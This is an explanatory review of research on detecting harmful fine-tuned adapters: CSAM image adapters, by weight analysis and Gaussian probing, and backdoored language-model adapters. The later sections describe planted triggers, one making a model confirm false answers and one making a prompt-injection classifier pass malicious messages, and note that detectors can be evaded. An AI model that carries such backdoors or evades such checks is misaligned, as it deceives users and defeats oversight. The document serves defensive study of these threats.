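A maker may train an adapter on a mixture of subjects. The researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% children, and scored them with the detector that had learned only from unmixed groups. The probability it assigned to "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the two always rose together). That probability passed 50% when about 55% of the pictures showed children. A hub that flagged only adapters scoring above 50% would therefore miss many trained on a minority of child pictures.

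This result shows that the detector handles in-between mixtures it never trained on. The researchers also describe it as direct evidence that a detector trained on a proxy can generalize toward the real target. But all the mixtures consist of harmless faces, so raising the share of children from 10% to 90% brings an adapter no closer to abuse.

In a related test, some faces were mixed into the training pictures of adapters for other subjects. A classifier distinguished these adapters from ones trained without faces at an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up 5% to 10% of the pictures, and perfectly when faces made up half.

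They also trained 60 adapters that showed a particular age group only when the prompt contained a rare trigger word, and 60 matching adapters that needed no trigger. A moderator who ran a triggered adapter without its trigger word would see nothing unusual. The AUROC for age was 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 for those with one. Among the triggered adapters, it was 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths.

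The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 however many groups there are, as the researchers' own shuffled-label test confirms. The paper wrongly compares its AUROC of 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three equally common groups. The score of 0.83 is still good, and the score for children is very good. The score for youths, a group that includes 15- to 17-year-olds, is much closer to chance than the paper's baseline suggests.

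A classifier could also perfectly separate the hidden-trigger adapters from the open ones. But all the hidden-trigger adapters used the same general technique, so this doesn't show that the classifier would recognize a trigger hidden in another way.

### What happens when someone alters the weights

To test robustness, the researchers altered age adapters and scored them with a detector that had trained only on unaltered ones.

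| Change to the weights | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Random noise, a quarter of the weights' typical size | 0.991 |
| Random noise, half their size | 0.989 |
| Random noise, equal to their size | 0.985 |
| Random noise, twice their size | 0.971 |
| All weights multiplied by 0.25 or by 4 | 0.992 |
| Every layer set to the same overall size | 0.992 |
| Weights stored with 16 bits each | 0.992 |
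| Weights stored with 8 bits each | 0.992 |
| Weights stored with 4 bits each | 0.990 |

Multiplying a layer by a positive number can't change u₁, as the small example showed, so the two resizing rows mainly confirm that the program works. Being unaffected by resizing is still an advantage over detectors that rely on the size of the weights. The noise results are more informative because random noise can change the direction of u₁. Noise twice the size of the weights might also ruin the adapter, which would defeat the uploader's purpose.

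The table leaves out the two "moderately effective" evasion techniques whose details the researchers withheld. The researchers also give no success rates for them, so readers can't tell whether the techniques lowered the AUROC to, say, 0.9 or 0.6.

### Recognizing children and recognizing abuse

A high child score means only that an adapter probably learned from pictures of children. A parent might train one on family photographs, or a clothing company on its children's catalog, and a detector that works as intended should flag both.

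Suppose a hub receives 10,000 adapters in a month, including 100 harmless ones of children and five made for CSAM. Even a detector that identified every child subject without error would flag 105 adapters, of which only 1 in 21 would be made for CSAM. Moderators couldn't generate images to find out which ones, because that could be illegal. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's history or a different detector.

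A harmless training set also doesn't prove a harmless purpose. Creţu and colleagues point out that an offender can personalize a model to a specific child with as few as 3 to 10 pictures, which may be ordinary photographs from the internet. The model can then combine the child with things it learned elsewhere. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless concepts. They trained image models on blond people and, separately, on people wearing glasses, and the models could generate blond people wearing glasses without having seen any. A parent and an offender could use the same photographs to make adapters with nearly identical weights.

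The detector could also miss adapters that contribute to abuse without depicting children. An age detector has no basis for flagging an adapter trained only on adult sexual content, even if somebody uses it with a model that can already generate images of children.

A hub could add a second detector, trained on lawful adult content, and prioritize adapters that score high on both. It is unclear whether this would work, because the method keeps only one direction per layer, and an adapter trained on abuse images might learn a direction that matches neither detector. Researchers could test this lawfully with a harmless combination, such as children wearing glasses. They would train one detector on children and another on glasses, then run both on adapters trained on images of children wearing glasses. If the two detectors missed most of those adapters, there would be little reason to expect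 better results for CSAM.

The AISI researchers acknowledge that their results don't guarantee success on CSAM adapters. They propose the method as one layer of moderation, alongside metadata checks and perceptual hashing, and hope that law enforcement and platform safety teams will test it in more realistic conditions. The test would need only the adapter files, so no one would have to generate an image or run a model. The developers of Gaussian probing, which measures a model's internal responses, have already gained access to CSAM adapters through authorized organizations. Running the age detector on the same files would show how many it detects.

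## Testing adapters by their internal responses

The AISI detector examines an adapter's weights without running it. Gaussian probing runs the adapter inside its base model, feeds in random noise and measures how the model responds. Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn introduced this method in April 2026 in *Evaluation without Generation*, and they are the only group to have reported results on real CSAM adapters. The method detected all 126, but that result is weaker evidence of how well it would work on a hub's uploads than it appears.

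### From random noise to a classification

The image generators that people customize on hubs start with random numbers, called noise. They remove a little of the noise at each step until the numbers encode a picture, which a separate component, the decoder, turns into pixels. At each step, the numbers pass through the model's layers, and every layer produces intermediate results called activations. An adapter changes the weights in some layers, so it changes the activations too.

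Gaussian probing has four stages:

1. The program loads the adapter into its base model.
2. It feeds in a block of noise, called a probe, without a prompt, and records the activations at a few chosen layers over 30 denoising steps.
3. It repeats this with more probes and averages the results.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adapters that people have already labeled, uses the averages to decide what kind of adapter it is.

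For one layer, the average is

Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is the j-th of m probes, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ(νⱼ) is the list of activations at step t. Take an invented case with two probes, two steps and a layer that produces only two numbers:

| Probe | Step 1 | Step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (3, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Both | | | (2.5, 2.5) |

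A second adapter, tested on the same noise, might average (2.5, 0.5). If CSAM adapters tend to raise the second number, the classifier can learn that from examples. Real layers produce far more numbers. The researchers combine several layers because no single layer was best on every measure.

The program never uses the decoder, so it produces no picture. Zewe (2026), in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes this as the main attraction and quotes Vinith Suriyakumar, who led the research, as saying "we never run the model all the way to the end". Where a run stops could matter because UK and US guidance treats data that someone can convert into an image as an image, according to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. When the AISI researchers reproduced the method on harmless adapters, they ran the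 whole denoising process, which leaves numbers that a decoder could turn into a picture.

### Why measure activations instead of weights

Some changes to a model's weights have a large effect on what it does, and others have almost none. Suppose an activation rises by 3 for each unit increase in weight a and doesn't depend on weight b. A classifier that takes the weights as input may learn to rely on b, whereas one that takes the activation as input can respond only to changes in a.

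The researchers make the same argument with calculus. For a small adapter, the shift in the activations is approximately JΔ, where Δ is the list of weight changes and J is a table of how sensitive each activation is to each weight. Weight changes that don't affect the computation add nothing to JΔ. The approximation gets worse as adapters get larger, so it explains why probing might work but doesn't prove that it does.

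Random noise is a natural input because the model starts from it in ordinary use, and testers don't have to guess what people will type. Other researchers have improved similar methods by adjusting the probes until the classifier works best. The Gaussian probing team chose not to, because adjusted probes might become more like inputs that generate CSAM, and a court might treat searching for such inputs as an attempt to generate it.

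### A controlled test on adult content

The team first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography for each of three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They chose each adapter's training settings at random so the classifier couldn't separate the groups by a setting such as rank. They then tested each adapter with 1,024 probes.

For comparison, they built a second classifier from the adapters' weights, after compressing each layer's changes into 256 random combinations. Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same picture collections as the training adapters. The researchers regard this as the best performance to expect, because they had removed most of the differences that complicate the task on a real hub.

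The near-perfect scores are a little strange given how briefly some of the adapters were trained. Training ran for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, so presumably around a quarter of the adapters trained for a single step, which is too short to teach a model much. If the classifiers sorted those correctly too, they were detecting traces of the training pictures in adapters that could hardly have produced such pictures. This fits the researchers' definition, which counts an adapter as harmful if somebody trained it directly on harmful material, regardless of what it can generate. A hub might accept that definition, but it leaves out merged models and combinations of individually harmless adapters.

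In the controlled test, detection also depended on which parts of the model the program measured. Some adapters change only the text encoder, and the program missed all of these when it measured only the image-making part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Measuring the text encoder as well raised recall by 28 percentage points.

### Subject matter or picture collection?

A harder version of the test used adapters from one ordinary collection and one adult collection that had both been left out of training. Probing still did well, but it outperformed the weight-based classifier only for SDXL. The weight-based classifier did better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

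The researchers suspected that the weight-based classifier was recognizing which collection an adapter came from, not its content. To check, they trained classifiers to tell apart adapters from two collections at a time. A method that responds only to sexual content should succeed when one collection is ordinary and the other is adult, but do no better than guessing when both are of the same kind. Probing behaved this way for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, while the weight-based classifier could tell collections apart whether or not their content differed. For SDXL, probing seemed to use information about both the content and the collection.

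Their conclusion that probing relies on the better signal, even where it scores lower, is only partly convincing. The weight-based classifier was tested on two collections that were not in its training data, so it can't have memorized their peculiarities. It may have used features that several adult collections share, such as similar framing, but its ability to recognize a collection doesn't prove that it detected adult content that way. Probing also did best, relative to the weight-based classifier, on the one model where the probing signal carried information about the collection.

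### The rescaling test

Better evidence came from adapters other people had made. The team downloaded roughly a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, about half for adult content, and labeled them using their descriptions, user reports and an automatic check of their sample pictures. The two classifiers did equally well at first.

The adult adapters had different training settings from the ordinary ones. Their median rank was 64, compared with 32, and their median learning rate was twice as high. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. A higher rank and a higher learning rate both tend to produce larger weight changes. A classifier given only the overall size of each layer's changes did about as well as the one that used the compressed weights.

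An uploader could easily exploit this by resizing an adapter's layers. The researchers simulated this attack by training both classifiers on unaltered adapters and testing them on adapters whose layers had all been set to the same size.

| Method | AUROC, original adapters | AUROC, resized adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

After resizing, the weight-based classifier was clearly less reliable, though the size of the drop is uncertain. The margin of error on its score grew from 0.012 to 0.095, giving a range of about 0.74 to 0.93, which just includes the original score. Probing became slightly better and more consistent.

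The resizing gives every layer the same size, which changes the balance between layers because a layer's size affects how strongly it acts on the picture. So the resizing doesn't strictly preserve what the adapters do, although the researchers describe it that way. They don't report checking whether the resized adapters still produced adult content.

Resizing is also the easiest attack to anticipate, and it does not affect the AISI method. The Gaussian probing team call for more research on other attacks and ask anyone who finds one to report it to them privately, so they can fix the weakness before the attack is published. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, who include researchers from both teams, still listed deliberate evasion as an open problem.

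### The test on real CSAM adapters

For the main test, the team added CSAM adapters held by authorized organizations and compared them with around a thousand ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. The researchers did not possess the CSAM adapters or handle any abuse images. The classifier had to label each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM. The team used cross-validation, which means training on most of the adapters, testing on the rest, and rotating until every adapter had been tested.

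Probing identified every CSAM adapter. With so few examples, the weight-based classifier performed worse, separating CSAM adapters from the others with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. That is not evidence against the AISI method, which compresses the weights differently and learned to recognize harmless subjects from few examples.

Zewe's article for MIT describes the result as "100 percent accuracy", but the correct term is recall. The method flagged every adapter in the CSAM class but also some outside it, so its accuracy was below 100%. The researchers warn against treating the result as near-perfect detection in practice.

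A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fair number of misses on a larger one. If a detector misses a share p of all CSAM adapters, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
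|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a detector that missed one CSAM adapter in seven would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

These bounds assume that the adapters are independent and representative of the ones a hub would receive, but neither assumption is certain. Europol describes makers who keep releasing new versions of their models. If the sample included several versions of one adapter, the classifier may have been trained on some and tested on nearly identical ones. If the 74 FLUX adapters came from only 15 makers, and a detector that recognized one of a maker's adapters always recognized the rest, the test would amount to 15 independent trials and the upper bound would rise from 4% to 18%.

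The researchers withheld the adapters' names, where they came from and how they were verified. That was the right decision, since these details could help people find the files, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the sample resembles what people upload to hubs. Organizations can only supply adapters that somebody has already found, so well-hidden ones are less likely to be in the sample.

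The classifier may also have relied on a shortcut of the kind the researchers found on Civitai. If the makers of the CSAM adapters tended to use different training software or base model versions from ordinary Civitai users, the classifier could have learned to recognize that difference. The resizing test suggests that probing is less vulnerable to such shortcuts than classifying raw weights is, but the team ran it on adult adapters and reported no such test for the CSAM class. A useful control would be harmless adapters made by the same people, or at least with the same tools.

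The test also had no separate group of harmless adapters depicting children. An ordinary sample from Civitai may contain very few of them, so the results don't show whether the classifier would flag an adapter trained on family photographs. The AISI age detector is meant to flag such adapters, so Gaussian probing would have a major advantage if it could tell them from CSAM adapters. The organizations that hold the CSAM adapters could check this by adding a few dozen lawful adapters of children to the test.

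### Two accounts of the false positives

The paper's text and a figure caption give slightly different false-positive rates. In the text, the rates are highest for FLUX.1-dev, where the classifier labeled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of adult ones as CSAM. The caption gives 2% to 4% for adult adapters and doesn't limit this to FLUX.

The caption may cover all three base models. If so, the FLUX figure, 1.90%, would round to the bottom of the range, and the rate for adult adapters would be higher on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that FLUX had the highest rates, unless the statement refers only to ordinary adapters. The caption may instead have combined the two FLUX figures and attributed both to adult adapters.

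The difference matters to a hub that allows adult content. The classifier wrongly flagged very few ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but moderators would have much more to review if it also flagged up to 4% of adult ones. The researchers note that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on CSAM. The rate for adult adapters is therefore an upper limit on the error rate until somebody investigates those files. The flags on ordinary adapters were probably all mistakes.

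One reason for the higher rate on FLUX may be the number of probes. The team used 512 for the other two models but only 4 for FLUX, a much larger model, because of computing limits and security restrictions around the CSAM adapters. Every adapter received the same noise, which should cancel much of the extra error from using fewer probes. If each adapter had received fresh noise, an average of 4 probes would be about 11 times noisier than an average of 512, since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of probes. More probes might still reduce the false flags, but the researchers don't report trying this on these adapters.

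Using more probes also takes more computation. With 512 probes and 30 steps, the program runs the model 15,360 times per adapter, about as much work as generating 512 pictures. With 4 probes, it runs the model 120 times. Civitai users have trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month, so the number of probes could determine whether a hub has enough computing power to check every upload.

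### Probing and weights on the same adapters

The AISI researchers tested Gaussian probing and their own singular-vector method on the same harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* gives these AUROCs:

| Task | Singular vectors | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age of faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven broad subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

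The singular vectors did better at fine distinctions within one kind of picture, and probing did slightly better at broad distinctions. In the seven-subject test, the singular vectors did better on age, genus, objects and land cover, and probing on birds, scenes and textures.

This comparison may underrate probing. The AISI version used activations from a single place in the middle of the image-generating network, although the original team got its best results with several layers. The singular-vector method combined 16 layers. Probing also needs a graphics card, while the singular-vector method runs on an ordinary processor.

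Probing's score of 0.986 on harmless subjects seems to conflict with the earlier finding that it could hardly tell one ordinary collection from another. The results probably differ because the earlier collections were mostly broad mixtures of everyday pictures, while each AISI adapter had learned one subject. But the earlier test also included a collection of paintings, which should be easy to tell from photographs, and the published averages don't show whether probing could do so.

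The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them helps, for example by averaging their probabilities. Suppose the singular-vector method gives an adapter a 45% chance of depicting birds and a 55% chance of depicting scenes, while probing gives 80% and 20%. The averages are 62.5% and 37.5%, so the combined detector picks birds, although the singular-vector method alone would have picked scenes.

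On 860 adapters that both methods had processed, combining the methods raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995, depending on the technique. The gain looks small because each method alone already scored close to 1. It is much clearer in the balanced accuracy, which is how often the detector picks the right subject, with every subject counted equally. Balanced accuracy was 74% for the singular vectors, 82% for probing, and 88% to 90% for the combinations. The best combination made a little over half as many mistakes as probing alone.

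Another version used the result from whichever method had higher confidence for each adapter. This was the singular-vector method 52% of the time, so neither method was redundant.

All of this work concerns harmless subjects. Nobody has published a comparison on CSAM adapters, for which a combined detector would be most useful but examples are fewest. Mai and colleagues point out that results on lawful substitutes may not carry over, because a model may represent the illegal content differently or offenders may train adapters in ways that researchers don't imitate. A new UK legal defense will allow approved organizations to run tests on CSAM adapters, but it isn't yet in operation.

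Gaussian probing uses no prompt, so it may also be less effective on adapters that have learned to show a subject only in response to a hidden trigger word. The AISI researchers tested their singular vectors on such adapters, but neither team reports testing Gaussian probing on them.

### Methods that need example pictures

*What Lurks Within?* describes PAIA, an earlier method that also examines a model's internal behavior without generating images. PAIA gives the fine-tuned model and its base model inputs related to a chosen concept, such as a celebrity, and measures how differently the two respond. It focuses on the late denoising steps, when the prompt has little influence, so an auditor doesn't need to know the trigger word. In tests on 320 models that the researchers trained and 690 from Civitai, PAIA was over 90% accurate and 18 to 40 times faster than methods that generate images.

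PAIA needs a few example pictures of the concept. This rules it out for CSAM in most settings because, as the Gaussian probing paper points out, the auditor would have to hold illegal images. It is much more promising for adapters that copy a real person's likeness. Someone who suspects an adapter depicts them could supply ordinary photographs of themselves, and the hub could check the adapter without creating new pictures of them. Celebrities made up 174 of the concepts in the Civitai test, but they are an easier case than private individuals because a base model can often already produce a celebrity's likeness.

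Gaussian probing recognizes categories, so it can't currently detect a specific individual. Mai and colleagues call that a more difficult problem and suggest studying whether activations contain enough information about identity for a moderator to rely on. They also describe a method that collects pictures a model isn't expected to be able to make, measures how badly the model reconstructs them, and looks for models with unusual results. Both teams' detectors work only on adapters, so full checkpoints and base models still need their own methods.

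Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose using several kinds of evidence together. Their framework has four parts:

- embedding analysis, which examines the numerical codes that a model uses to represent words or pictures
- trajectory classification, which examines the path from noise toward a picture
- parameter inspection, which examines the weights
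- neural network encoding, which turns a network into a compact description that another program can analyze

The framework is meant to work without generating suspicious images, even when uploaders have disguised the prompts. The AISI results support the general idea, since combining weights and activations worked better than using either alone. But Budd and colleagues leave controlled experiments to future work, so the framework has no error rates to compare with those of the other methods.

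### A hypothetical month at a large hub

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 adapters in a month, and 100 of them are made for CSAM. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real share. Suppose also that the detector catches all 100, as it did in the test. The number of false flags then depends on how often it flags the other 99,900.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
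|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1% | 999 | 1,099 | 9% |
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 4,306 | 2% |

If a moderator needed 20 minutes to investigate each flag, false flags would take 333 hours at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 1,400 hours at 4.21%. Each investigation may take longer, because the moderator can't generate pictures to check whether the adapter is harmful.

The hub could require more confidence before it flags an adapter. In the published test, the classifier chose the most probable of the three classes, and the researchers don't report how many CSAM adapters it would catch at a stricter threshold.

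A hub could also require the singular-vector detector to flag the same upload. If that detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless uploads, and its errors were independent of Gaussian probing's, the 999 false flags would fall to about 50. The errors would probably overlap, though, because a harmless adapter trained on pictures of children could mislead both.

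## Finding hidden triggers in language-model adapters

A backdoored language-model adapter, which misbehaves only when a trigger appears in its input, is mainly dangerous to the people who download it. Exact hashing can block a known backdoored adapter, but a new one is much harder to recognize because the moderator doesn't know the trigger or what it makes the adapter do.

Researchers have looked for these backdoors by examining adapters' weights and by running test prompts. Both approaches can work almost perfectly on backdoors like the ones used to develop the detector, but they often do much worse on others.

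### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who suggest a wrong answer. The backdoored version seems normal without the phrase "Quartz ledger", but the phrase makes it agree with the user instead, so it will confirm that Quito is the capital of Peru.

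Standard accuracy tests don't reveal hidden triggers. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompt injections, which are messages that try to override an AI system's instructions. A clean adapter classified 111 of 116 test messages correctly (95.7%), and a strongly backdoored one classified 110 correctly (94.8%). When the trigger was placed in front of the 60 malicious messages, the backdoored adapter labeled all of them as harmless.

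Guessing the trigger is infeasible without some clue. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. There are therefore about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years.

Letting the model write without a prompt isn't a good way to find a trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 unprompted outputs from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor, and using that text as a prompt wouldn't have activated it.

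Testers may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words can also activate a backdoor. A Microsoft scanner searches more systematically, by finding training examples that the model has memorized and using them to reconstruct possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

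### Five statistics from the weights

A detector that uses only an adapter's weights can work without the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, assume that a backdoor is a simple rule that produces a particular behavior when a certain phrase appears. They expect such a rule to concentrate most of the adapter's weight change in one direction, whereas an ordinary task should spread it over several.

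The strengths of these directions are the singular values of ΔW, the σ's in the method for image adapters described earlier. Suppose one adapter has singular values (10, 1, 1) and another has (4, 4, 4). Both add up to 12, but the first set is much more concentrated.

| Statistic | Calculation | (10, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 10 | 4 |
| Overall size | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²) | 10.1 | 6.9 |
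| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃) | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.57 | 1.10 |

In the last row, pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of the total. For the first adapter, the shares are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal and falls toward zero as one share approaches 1. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures how much a few extreme entries stand out from the rest of ΔW, and it can't be calculated from the singular values alone.

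The detector computes all five measures for each of four parts of an attention layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier then learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each number.

The results changed between versions of the paper. An earlier abstract, which the ICLR conference lists as *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, describes 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for one base model, Llama-3.2-3B. It reports 97% accuracy with "less than 2% false positives". The later version reports 100% accuracy on three base models.

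The later version uses 500 adapters for each base model to train the detector and set its threshold, then measures accuracy on another 100, half of them clean. If the earlier test also used 50 clean adapters, a single false alarm would produce a 2% false-alarm rate. The detector also seems to have changed, since other researchers describe the original as using five numbers per adapter, not 20. A detector redesigned after one test needs fresh adapters for the next, because otherwise its improvement may partly reflect a redesign that fits the adapters already tested.

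A detector that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a false-positive rate of almost 6%. The test was also easy because the backdoored adapters used the same two triggers in training and testing. The researchers also appear to have applied LoRA only at the layer the detector examines, whereas people usually adapt many layers. When they tried other layers, early ones gave a much weaker signal.

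The theory behind the detector also fits some models better than others. Concentration was the most useful single statistic of the five for Qwen, entropy for Gemma and kurtosis for Llama.

### Test prompts and a weight statistic on the same adapters

Lelle compared the two approaches on 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Four adapters were clean, and the other 30 had backdoors that worked anywhere from about a third of the time to almost always.

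For the behavioral test, Lelle put each of about 20 phrases in front of malicious messages and recorded how often the adapter then labeled them harmless. The results for all the phrases give two measures. The mean attack rate is their average, and the outlier gap is the highest rate minus that average. Here is an invented example with five phrases:

| Adapter | Share of malicious messages labeled harmless, by phrase | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
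|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 0.02, 0, 0.03, 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Backdoored | 0, 0, 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The gap is good at revealing a backdoor that responds to one phrase, and the mean at revealing one that responds to many.

The trigger was a citation of a document from one series of technical standards. Adapters with a strong backdoor also responded to citations of other documents in that series about 96% of the time, but to similar citations from other organizations only 17% of the time. Lelle therefore ran the test with the trigger among the phrases, then with citations of other documents in the series but not the trigger, and finally with neither.

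The weight statistic measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes across the model, and it uses no prompts. The adapter changes the model in 196 places, and the statistic is the standard deviation of the typical change size across those places.

| Test | AUROC | Backdoored adapters caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts including the trigger, either measure | 1.000 | 30 |
| Prompts including only its relatives, either measure | 1.000 | 30 |
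| Prompts with neither, outlier gap | 0.908 | 25 |
| Prompts with neither, mean attack rate | 0.925 | 26 |
| Weight statistic | 1.000 | 30 |

All the backdoors that the prompts missed were weak ones, and the weight statistic caught them.

The catch rates are for thresholds that Lelle chose so that none of the four clean adapters would be flagged, which guaranteed zero false alarms on those adapters. In a later experiment, another clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, so the threshold of 0.025 would have flagged it. That experiment used 45 phrases, and a longer list gives a clean adapter more chances to produce an outlier.

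The margin for the weight statistic is also thin. The lowest backdoored adapter scored about 1% above the highest clean one. By the published figures, this gap is about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as roughly ten times that spread.

It isn't clear that the statistic detects backdoors. Lelle also measured three adapters in which an attempted backdoor had failed, so the trigger did nothing, and all three scored above every clean adapter. The statistic may respond to unusual training examples whether or not they produce a backdoor, in which case harmless but unusual examples might raise it too. A hub might still want to know about a failed attack, but it wouldn't want to flag every adapter with unusual training data.

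Lelle also rejects the idea that backdoors concentrate an adapter's changes in one direction, since measures of concentration did little better than chance at telling backdoored adapters from clean ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64. I think that goes too far, because the entropy of the feed-forward layers was lower in backdoored adapters, as we would expect if the idea were right, and it separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.917.

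### Why the prompts transferred and the weights didn't

Lelle then repeated the comparison on other base models. Using the prompts with the threshold from the first model, Lelle correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B and all four on Llama 3.2 1B, although only one adapter in each group was clean.

The weight statistic did not transfer. The table shows the AUROC on each model for this statistic and for the average size of the changes, one of 19 statistics that Lelle tried.

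| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | Unevenness of the changes | Average size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The perfect score for Llama is weak evidence. An uninformative statistic would perfectly separate three adapters from three others, in either direction, about one time in ten, so a few of 19 such statistics might do it by chance.

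The prompts measure how often an adapter gives a wrong answer, and this rate means the same thing for every base model. A clean adapter should rarely change its answer because of an irrelevant phrase. The clean adapter for the 7B model had an outlier gap of 0.016, close to the 0.015 for a clean adapter on the smaller model.

The size of a weight change can't be compared directly across adapters, because it depends on the base model, the adapter's rank and the random numbers that training starts from. A backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of that variation on the 7B model. The threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every rank-32 adapter, including the clean ones. A hub can read the rank from the files and set a threshold for each combination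 of rank and base model, but on the 7B model none of the 19 statistics worked well enough for any threshold to help.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, reached a similar conclusion. Khilar quotes it as finding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Detection also depends on which phrases the test prompts include. A second trigger was a longer phrase made mostly of common words, and the backdoor responded only to close variants of it. When the test phrases included none of these variants, the outlier gap could not distinguish three backdoored adapters (0.019, 0.025 and 0.031) from a clean one (0.029). The mean attack rate did better, clearly flagging two of the three, but the third was right at the threshold.

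It is also hard to predict which phrases will be close enough to the trigger. The Llama model, trained on the same examples with the first trigger, learned to respond to the trigger's first word, a common preposition. A meaningless phrase that began with the same letters activated the two strongest backdoors 85% to 90% of the time. A set of test phrases that works well on one base model may therefore work poorly on another.

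Lelle's task made misbehavior easy to recognize because the adapter could give only two answers and the tester knew which was right. An adapter for a chatbot or a coding assistant can misbehave in many more ways. A tester might include the trigger by chance and still not notice a subtle flaw in the code the model writes.

### Naming the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method could give testers a better starting point, because it is designed to identify part of the trigger. It measures how strongly the weight changes in a fine-tuned model act on each token in the model's vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, since any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The token rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

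The solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score in clean models. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model, against an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in clean ones. Its score is 0.4 standard deviations above average. If "ledger" scores 4, against an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its score is 5 standard deviations above average, which makes it the leading candidate for the trigger despite its lower raw score.

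In the capital-cities example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A tester could then try phrases containing the top-ranked token and confirm the backdoor if the model changes its answer.

These were fully fine-tuned models with fewer than half a billion weights, not adapters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion. Researchers have published attacks designed to resist existing defenses, and Khilar found that someone who knows this method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors learned from training examples.

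### Familiar attacks and new ones

A detector trained on labeled adapters can fail when an attacker uses a new kind of attack. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first detector for backdoored adapters, along with PADBench, a large collection of clean and backdoored adapters. The paper reported that the detector also worked on kinds of attack that were not in its training set.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested that ability more thoroughly in *Z-PEFT*, using PADBench's 13,300 adapters. Their own detector also uses singular values, but it calculates 16 statistics separately for each attention head, one of many small units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Averaging over the whole layer might hide a backdoor that affects only a few heads.

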